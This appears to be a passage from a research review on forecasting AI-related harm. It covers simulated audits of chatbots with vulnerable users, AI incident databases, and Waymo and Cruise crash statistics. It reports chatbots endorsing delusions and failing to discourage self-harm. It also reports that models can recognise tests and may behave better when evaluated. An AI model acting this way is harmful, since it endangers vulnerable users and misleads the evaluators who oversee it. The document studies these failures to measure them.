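Simulation also allowed an experiment that would be impossible with a real patient. In 482 conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let both versions continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower in the corrected version, a small improvement.

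### Do milder users get a weaker version?

SIM-VAIL included psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims, and their conversations scored significantly lower. This is some evidence that the worst behaviour depends on the user's vulnerability. But part of the difference may come from the scoring, because reassurance that is harmless to a healthy person can count as concerning for someone with OCD.

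The MIT results show that chatbots also fail before a crisis is obvious. But the early messages all came from simulated people heading toward a crisis, so they don't represent the many users who have a strange idea and never become ill.

There is better evidence that the failure becomes more common as conversations get longer. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same chat, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users who expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers set the length, which avoids the problem that troubled people choose to chat for longer. However, all of the extracts came from people who had been harmed.

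A direct test would give one simulated user the same suspicion at different strengths, from a passing doubt to certainty, and count how often the chatbot agreed at each. If agreement fell gradually as the suspicion weakened, that would suggest that ordinary users meet a weaker form of the same failure. If the failures stopped abruptly below some level of conviction, severe cases would be a poor guide to milder ones.

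### From a failure rate to a number of people

A failure rate becomes a forecast only when combined with three other quantities:

*H* = *N* × *s* × *f* × *h*

Here *H* is the expected number of harms, *N* the number of conversations, *s* the share of them that resemble the scenario, *f* the failure rate in that scenario, and *h* the chance that a failure hurts someone who would otherwise have been unharmed. The following numbers are invented.

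| Term | Severe harm | Milder harm |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, conversations in a month | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| *s*, share that resemble the scenario | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| *f*, failure rate | 10% | 20% |
| *h*, chance that a failure hurts someone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| *H*, expected harms | 10 | 4,000 |

The company knows *N*, and simulation can estimate *f*. Someone has to search real conversations to find *s* and track what happens to real people to find *h*. If *s* and *h* could each be ten times higher or lower, the number of severe harms could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000 instead of ten, however precisely researchers had measured the failure rate.

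The severity ratio in this example is 400 milder harms for each severe one. Only a factor of two comes from simulation (20% against 10%), and the remaining factor of 200 comes from the guesses about *s* and *h*. The number of conversations cancels out.

Simulation is more useful for forecasting relative change. If *s* and *h* stay the same, harms fall in proportion to the failure rate, so a drop from GPT-4o's 50.3% to GPT-5.4's 15.6% would prevent 69% of the harms that arise in this way. But *h* may change, because a better model's remaining failures could be subtler or more persuasive.

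A rare attempt to measure *s* comes from a mental-health chatbot called Ash. For *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Ash's maker, had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six (1%) involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in all six Ash had directed the user to crisis services. They conclude that Ash fails to direct such users to crisis services in at most 0.5% of all conversations. That is an upper limit on *s* × *f*, and it is low largely because such conversations are uncommon. Six successes out of six are compatible with an *f* of up to 46%. A general-purpose chatbot would also have a different *s*.

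OpenAI has a way to estimate *s* × *f* without defining a scenario first. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates seen after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, at 1.7 per 100,000 conversations instead of 35.2.

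Even that error is small compared with the uncertainty in the invented example. But a random sample of conversations will usually miss the rarest failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The method also doesn't measure *h*.

### Simulated people and real ones

Real users can be harder to understand than simulated ones because they may write in ways a test writer would be unlikely to think of. One user of the Ash app had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how imminent it was, and the app's safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code.

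Simulators are improving. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) used 516 psychotherapy cases to build a simulator of how a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed its simulated patients and rated their authenticity at 4.60 out of 5. Li and colleagues still caution that any safety estimate depends on how valid the simulator is. A simulated patient can sound convincing for 15 minutes even if its beliefs would not change as a real patient's would over several months.

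Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor" because real patients are more varied than 30 profiles. But the risk in the average real conversation could easily be lower than in SIM-VAIL, because SIM-VAIL's simulated users were trying to provoke unsafe replies.

### Whether the tested model is the one people used

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make *f* too low. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests but only 5.4% of real conversations. Weilnhammer's team found no sign that any chatbot had recognised their audit, though a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

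Researchers also usually reach a model through an API, a connection meant for programmers, as SIM-VAIL did throughout. This can bypass the instructions and safety filters of the consumer app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of simulated conversation through the API and through ChatGPT. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and reversed, so no simple correction would convert one result into the other.

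Results from the same API can change over time. In tests of GPT-5 in August 2025, harmful behaviours outnumbered protective ones by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same prompts under the same model name in October, protective behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a wide margin. Someone who re-ran an August case in October could have wrongly concluded that the failure was a fluke.

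Companies also withdraw old models, and users may not know which one they used. In the passages that Moore and colleagues replayed, the model behind 26% of the original replies was unknown. An investigator who learns of a death a year later may therefore be unable to re-run the case unless the company has kept the exact model, its instructions and any information it had stored about the user.

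## AI incident databases: which harms become records

Researchers can only re-run a case that somebody has noticed. Those outside the AI companies often look for cases in three public databases, built largely from news reports. These databases are a poor source for estimating how many milder harms accompany each severe one, because a harm has to attract attention several times before it becomes a record, and milder harms seldom do.

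### How the three databases collect entries

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to send in articles about incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports that 123 named contributors sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions the database had received. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some run searches. Human editors decide what to include. They count any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, so a self-driving car that runs a red light without hitting anyone qualifies.

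The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. A news platform supplies articles grouped by event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. An event is an incident if it led to actual harm, for example to someone's health, property or legal rights, and a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm but did not.

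The third database is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Anyone can submit an entry, and reviewers check it before publication (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025). AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). If someone slowly and privately grows surer of a mistaken idea, the change is neither sudden nor public, so it doesn't fit this definition. AIAAIC has a separate category for broader "issues", and *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counted 411 issues and 1,009 incidents in September 2024. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents,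 used 1,478 entries from the repository.

| Database | Source of entries | Unrealised harm | Entries in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submissions that editors review | Near harm counts as an incident | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | News clusters that language models sort | Counts separately, as a hazard | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| AIAAIC | Submissions that reviewers check | Counts as an incident | 1,478 |

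### One event, several records

The OECD's total is six times the AIID's, but the OECD can count the same event more than once. Its software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event that appear more than four days apart can become separate records. A death might be recorded when it happens, again when the family sues and again when the company settles.

Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of records grew almost tenfold, but there were too few distinct cases to show any trend.

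A single record can also cover many people. In the AIID, the same search found two records for 2024, each about one suicide, and 12 for 2025, which a language model estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of the increase in harms came from two records, one about chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harm and the other about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, whatever the cause.

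The OECD's AI incident monitor groups the dozen patients whom the psychiatrist Keith Sakata saw in 2025 under one record, *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises*. According to an AI-generated note, the event counts as an incident because chatbots played an "indirect but pivotal" role. Software produced this classification from a news article, so an entry in the monitor is not evidence that anyone has investigated the cause.

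Human editors have a similar problem deciding where an incident begins and ends. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) ask whether this was one incident or one for each family. They also describe a proposal to list "variants", cases where the same system harms someone else in a similar way for the same reasons. Sidhu and colleagues still list how to count repeated failures as an open problem.

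The way a database groups harms into records can make a severity ratio meaningless. If one record describes a death and another describes a fault that mildly harmed a million users, counting records gives a ratio of one severe harm to one mild harm, rather than one to a million.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. For example, the harm might be that a man sleeps badly for a month because he stays up talking to a chatbot.

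| Filter | What has to happen | How the man's case could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | He doesn't realise how little he is sleeping |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's part in it | He blames stress at work |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | He never mentions it to a doctor |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The doctor's notes stay private |
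| Capture | A database picks up the report | He complains online, but no contributor sees the post |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors decide that poor sleep is not an incident |

Losses at each filter multiply, as they did in the search of hospital notes for chatbot use. Suppose that severe harms pass each filter 80% of the time and mild ones 20%. The shares that become records are

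0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 for severe harms, and 0.2⁶ = 0.000064 for mild ones

A severe harm is about 4,100 times as likely as a mild one to become a record in the database. A thousand severe harms would produce 262 records, while a million mild ones would produce 64. Someone who read only the records would conclude that mild harm was rarer, even though it was a thousand times as common.

The percentages are invented, and the real gap may be smaller because a mild harm that passes the first filters is probably unusually striking, which would help it pass the rest. If mild harms passed each of the first two filters 20% of the time and each of the other four 60% of the time, there would be about 51 severe records for each mild one, which would still hide a large amount of milder harm.

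The filters also select for news value more than for severity. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) includes a glitch in which Snapchat's chatbot posted an image that some users mistook for a photo of their own wall or ceiling. But a death that looks ordinary, as heart attacks did among patients taking the painkiller Vioxx, could go unrecorded because nobody connects it to an AI system. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favour sudden, novel harms to people who speak English and can make themselves heard. They expect slow or diffuse harms to be the least likely to appear.

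### What two recent analyses found

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. The most common harms were psychological or affected children's dignity and reputation. Misuse, weak governance and unsuitable deployment accounted for more of the incidents than model defects did. Jiao and colleagues treat this finding about causes as provisional because two coders who classified the causes separately agreed only moderately.

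The study also reports that harm to one child often goes with harm to children more widely. This pattern is partly a product of the method, because the coding scheme called for one individual harm and one population-level harm for each incident. That makes it weaker evidence than it appears that severe cases forecast milder ones. Nobody measured how many other children each incident had affected. The study also could not estimate how common any harm is among children who use AI, because it had no count of those children to use as a denominator.

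Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. They merged duplicate records from the three databases into 9,001 incidents since 2016. For 1,901 of these, a company involved had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both before and after the incident. In half of those cases, neither the earlier filings nor the next one mentioned that type of risk. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies reported only 33 of the actual incidents in their filings.

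These gaps suggest that company filings will not make up for what the news misses. For example, Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclosed little about the risks of unsafe use of their chatbots or overreliance on them. The gaps don't mean that anyone broke the law, because the SEC requires companies to disclose only what would matter to investors. The study's test for disclosure was also generous. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, the study counted the incident as disclosed because Alphabet had already warned investors about "harmful content". The study excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

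### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The number of new records in a year is the product of three quantities:

records = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The number of records can triple even though a product has become safer. This happens if use triples, harms per use fall by half, and journalists become twice as likely to report each harm. The number of records can also stay flat while a product gets worse, if a smaller share of harms is recorded.

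Insurers would like a figure for AI comparable to road deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to approximate one for the most advanced AI systems by dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage. The incident index averaged the growth of four series: AIID records, lawsuits, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish on matters such as harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index combined counts of users and messages with measures of computation and business spending.

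From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by just over 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio, leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn. It fell clearly in 44 of the 45 versions, and missing data explain at least part of the exception.

That is good evidence that the result does not depend on one odd series, but all the series could be biased in the same direction. If the share of harms reaching the index had dropped from, say, 10% to 2%, the ratio would have fallen this far even with no change in the true rate of harm. This is plausible, because reporters lose interest in failures that have become routine, and Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown. They also acknowledge that the incident index is a weak measure, since it mixes harm that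 occurred with misuse that a company stopped. In the one comparison that used a single company's data for both halves of the ratio, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold in a year while messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only an eighth.

The ratio also leaves out severity. Trout and colleagues observe that the worst incidents went from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. And usage can be the wrong denominator. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used it, so a rate of harm per user would be a poor measure of the risk to girls like them.

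Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. On these figures, the number of conversations with bad responses rose by two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

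Hardly any of this came from incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning and applied it to other companies' chatbots and to both years. The failure rates came from OpenAI's tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so the true rates are probably lower. The direction of change is more believable than the totals, but the researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had not.

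### Two ways to estimate what the databases miss

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates the number of unseen cases from the overlap between two lists. Suppose that one database lists 400 incidents of some kind, another lists 300, and 100 appear in both. The first database has caught a third of the incidents in the second. If it has also caught a third of all incidents, the total is

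400 × 300 / 100 = 1,200

The two lists together contain 600 different incidents, and an estimated 600 more are missing from both, for a total of 1,200. The 95% interval for that total is about 1,030 to 1,360, accounting only for sampling error.

Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two databases assumes that being in one makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. This is unrealistic for the AIID and the OECD monitor, which probably draw on many of the same news sources, so both will include famous cases and miss those that no journalist covers. Suppose there are 500 prominent incidents, of which each database catches 60%, and 5,000 obscure ones, of which each catches 2%. Each would have 400 entries, with about 182 in common, and the estimated total would be about 880 instead of the true 5,500.

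Missed duplicates instead raise the estimate. If analysts recognised only 80 of the 100 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate would rise from 1,200 to 1,500. Allmendinger and colleagues instructed their language model to keep records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same incident, because a wrong merge erases an incident. That is sensible for a catalogue, but it would inflate a capture-recapture estimate.

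Another approach is to assume nothing about the missing incidents and work out the most extreme possibilities. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest doing this for AI incidents with partial-identification bounds, a technique they take from the economist Charles Manski. If a share *p* of recorded incidents are severe, and a share *u* of all incidents go unrecorded, the true share of severe incidents lies between

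(1 − *u*)*p* and (1 − *u*)*p* + *u*

The lower bound applies if none of the missing incidents are severe, and the upper bound applies if all of them are. The gap between the bounds is *u*, the unrecorded share of incidents. In this example, 60% of the recorded incidents are severe.

| Share of incidents unrecorded | Lowest possible severe share | Highest possible severe share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 64% |
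| 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 94% | 3.6% | 97.6% |

The 50% row matches the first capture-recapture example, and 94% is the median under-reporting rate that researchers found for drug reactions. At 94%, the records are compatible with anything from 27 milder harms for every severe one to about 40 severe harms for every milder one. It seems safe to assume that unrecorded incidents are severe less often than recorded ones, which would cut the upper limit on the severe share of all incidents to 60%. That assumption leaves the lower limit, which matters more for forecasting milder harm, at 3.6%.

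### What the databases are good for

One well-documented record can show that a new kind of harm is possible and how it happened. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues point out that the software's mistake was ordinary, and that the serious consequences came from the school's procedure, in which nobody confirmed the alert before the police responded. Other schools can learn from this case without knowing how often such detectors fail.

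The records could include more about how systems fail and how companies fix them. Srivastava and Sah note that most classification schemes leave out how much human oversight a system had when it failed, which was the crucial detail in the Baltimore case. Popchanovska and colleagues add that news reports tend to cover lawsuits, fines and public statements, while companies usually don't disclose engineering fixes.

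Paeth and colleagues describe the AIID's purpose as making similar incidents less likely to recur. It was modelled on a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and its editors did not set out to measure incident rates. Outside reports can also reveal incidents that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

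Mengesha and colleagues, who include the AIID's Sean McGregor, go further and argue that researchers should use the public record and allow for its flaws, because mandatory reporting still covers few AI systems. They treat recorded harms as a minimum for the true number, which is reasonable if most of the allegations are true. They also argue that a comparison between two years can be sound even when both counts are far too low, because a constant bias cancels out. But publicity about chatbots and suicide grew a great deal between 2024 and 2025, so the bias may not have stayed constant. For harms this private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies instead.

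## Driverless cars: crash reports with a known mileage

Unlike the incident databases, crash reports on driverless cars can sometimes be turned into rates. American companies must report crashes to the government, from dented bumpers to deaths, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes how far its cars have driven. Researchers can therefore calculate separate rates for severe and milder harms and see whether one would have predicted the other.

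### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires only the companies it names to report crashes. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. An unverified allegation in a news story or a lawsuit is enough to start the reporting deadline, and penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

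| What happened | Driverless system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
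| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

Until the rules were amended in June 2025, companies had to report every crash involving a driverless system, however slight. They had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and had to send an update within ten days. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports and the monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

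NHTSA now expects about 2,810 five-day reports of more serious crashes and 2,615 monthly reports of milder ones involving driverless systems each year. That is slightly less than one milder crash for each more serious one, but the ratio depends heavily on how NHTSA defines the two categories. The same crashes would have produced a higher ratio under the old rules.

Whether a vehicle was towed is a clear criterion, but it is a weaker measure of severity for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, because operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed 2,450 crashes of automated vehicles and found 791 in which only the automated vehicle needed towing, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did.

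The order does not require companies to report their mileage, and NHTSA declined to add this requirement when people asked for it in 2026. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and says investigators can ask for mileage later. California already requires operators to report their mileage to the state, according to VDOT, Virginia's transport department.

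Crash counts for Level 2 systems are even harder to interpret. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some manufacturers learn of a crash almost immediately from the car's data, while others may not learn of it unless the owner contacts them. A company with better crash detection can therefore appear to have more dangerous cars.

### Waymo's crashes by severity

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts below are calculated from the company's published differences and percentages. The intervals are Poisson intervals based on those counts, with the human rates taken as exact. This simplification makes little difference because the human rates are based on billions of miles of driving.

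| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

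The company has an obvious interest in the result, but it uses public crash reports and publishes the data needed to repeat the analysis. An earlier comparison using similar methods, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), passed peer review. It covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* also reports this result.

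NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate of injury crashes to account for them. If Waymo did this by dividing by 0.68, the police-reported rate was about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate was still 74% lower than that. Waymo did not adjust the human rates of crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. If some of those crashes also go unreported, its cars compare even better than the table shows.

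The correction for unreported crashes matters more for minor crashes. Waymo puts the unreported share of property-damage crashes at 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which would make the true number 2.5 or 3.3 times the police count. The mildest harms are therefore the hardest to compare, even on public roads with police records.

Driverless cars also have fewer people in them to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car. Jang also compared 167 driverless crashes with police-reported crashes involving human drivers, and found that 28% of the driverless crashes injured someone, against 66% of the human-driver crashes. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as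 injury crashes. This is good reason to think empty seats explain only a small part of Waymo's lower injury rate per mile.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, dealt with under-reporting differently. Its researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept those a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than raising the count of human drivers' crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 22% qualified. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026), close to Waymo's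 own figure.

A weakness of this method is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model apply a similar standard, and the model classed 7.5% of injury crashes as not reportable because the description never mentioned the injury. But at the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. If its true rate were that high, the IIHS researchers would have to have missed more than two-thirds of them. There is also a bias against the driverless cars, because the human count leaves out crashes that people should have reported to the police but did not.

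Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, over which an average human driver in the study would have had about two crashes.

### Heinrich's 300, 29 and 1

Safety managers have long hoped for a fixed ratio between minor and severe accidents. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that among 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Managers often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich concluded that preventing the common minor accidents would also prevent the rare major ones. If the ratio were fixed, one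 major injury would also imply 29 minor ones.

Later researchers could not check Heinrich's figures against the original records, but Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore tested his idea on new data from more than 25,000 workplaces in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018). Workplaces with more of the less severe incidents were more likely to have a death, though this link was weaker for milder incidents. Whether the results formed a triangle depended on how Yorio and Moore defined the levels of severity.

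The study supports a weaker claim than Heinrich's. A workplace with many minor injuries is probably more dangerous than a similar one with few, but there is no reason to expect 29 minor injuries for each major one. Preventing the minor injuries would not necessarily prevent the deaths either, because a careless employer could cause both in different ways.

Suppose a warehouse has 280 minor injuries a year from handling boxes, and its forklifts cause another 20 minor injuries and one severe one. The severity ratio is 300. If new gloves prevent 90% of the box injuries, the total number of minor injuries falls by 84%, from 300 to 48. The forklifts are as dangerous as before, but a manager who trusted the ratio would expect severe injuries to fall by 84% too. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had similarly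 mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from such disasters.

Heinrich's ratio is most likely to hold when the same event causes both outcomes and which one occurs depends on chance. A dropped hammer, for example, may land on the floor or on someone's head. The ratio of polio infections to paralysed patients is useful for much the same reason, since every case begins with the same virus.

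### The severity ratio for human drivers fails for Waymo

Waymo's figures make it possible to test a severity ratio that comes from human drivers. Among the crashes expected with human drivers, there are about 17 with milder injuries for each one with a serious injury or death:

(1,024 − 58) / 58 ≈ 17

A forecast based only on Waymo's three serious crashes would therefore be about 50 milder ones, but there were 180. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the human ratio of milder to serious crashes applied to Waymo, 180 milder crashes would go with about 11 serious ones, and the probability of three or fewer would be below 1%. Removing the adjustment for unreported crashes would lower the human ratio to 11 milder crashes per serious one and make the forecast less accurate.

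Missing records could explain the difference. Waymo does not count a crash as serious until it has obtained the police report, and about seven uncounted serious crashes would make its ratio match the human one. But Waymo's cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, which is a good reason to expect a different ratio.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
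|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| All injury crashes | 1,024 | 183 |

Rear-end collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% for human drivers. In most of Waymo's, another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. Smart Cities Dive reports that, in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Waymo has nearly eliminated injury crashes at intersections, where 27% of fatal crashes happen, according to eWeek. It has had less success preventing its cars from being hit from behind, which depends partly on other drivers. If the crashes Waymo prevents tend to be the more violent ones, severe injuries will fall faster than mild ones.

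A severity ratio measured on one product may therefore be wrong for its replacement, even when both do the same job on the same streets. This could also happen with a new version of a chatbot. If an update stopped the model from endorsing delusions but did not change its everyday flattery, severe cases would become a worse guide to milder harm.

### What one Cruise crash revealed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact.

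This single case exposed a fault in how the car responded after a collision. Other Cruise cars ran the same software and could have responded the same way, so the need for a fix was clear even without a crash rate, and Cruise recalled its fleet to change the response.

Even many minor crashes might never have revealed the fault, because moving out of traffic after a light bump is usually right and becomes dangerous only when someone is under the car. Similarly, a chatbot that encourages users to trust their own judgement may be helpful in most conversations but dangerous when the user is becoming psychotic.

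The crash gave almost no information about how often such events would happen. Assuming that Cruise's cars had driven 5 million miles without a driver, one event in that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles, by the same Poisson calculation as for a single case of polio. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise but could not calculate even an ordinary crash rate, because it had no mileage figure.

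The case also shows how much the public record depends on what a company chooses to report. Cruise left out of its first reports to NHTSA that the car had dragged the woman, and later paid a penalty for the omission. Someone who had only those reports would have known that the car hit a pedestrian, but not that its response had made her injuries worse.

### No deaths in 100 million miles

Deaths are so rare that even a fleet with a perfect record may not have driven far enough to prove that it is safer than human drivers. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

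e^(−*rm*) = 0.05, which gives *rm* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*m*

By the rule of three, the rule of thumb used earlier for chatbot re-runs, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death could still have a true rate as high as 3 deaths per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, human drivers would have a 30% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death, so the same record would be weak evidence that a driverless fleet was safer.

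The distance needed to show that a fleet's rate is below 1.2 rises with each death.

| Deaths so far | Upper limit after 100 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 646 million |

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of reaching 250 million miles without a death, so it would probably have to drive much further to prove that it was safer.

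The rule also helps interpret Waymo's results for individual cities. The company lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either. In Los Angeles its cars had driven 67.1 million miles, so the upper limit on the rate of these crashes is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they had driven only 8.6 million miles, so the upper limit is 0.35. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the lack of serious-injury crashes there could easily be luck.

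Waymo does not report a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it considers even 271.3 million miles too few for a statistically significant result. The national figure of 1.2 is also only a rough comparison for its cars, because it counts people killed on all kinds of road, while Waymo's analysis counts vehicles involved in crashes on city streets.

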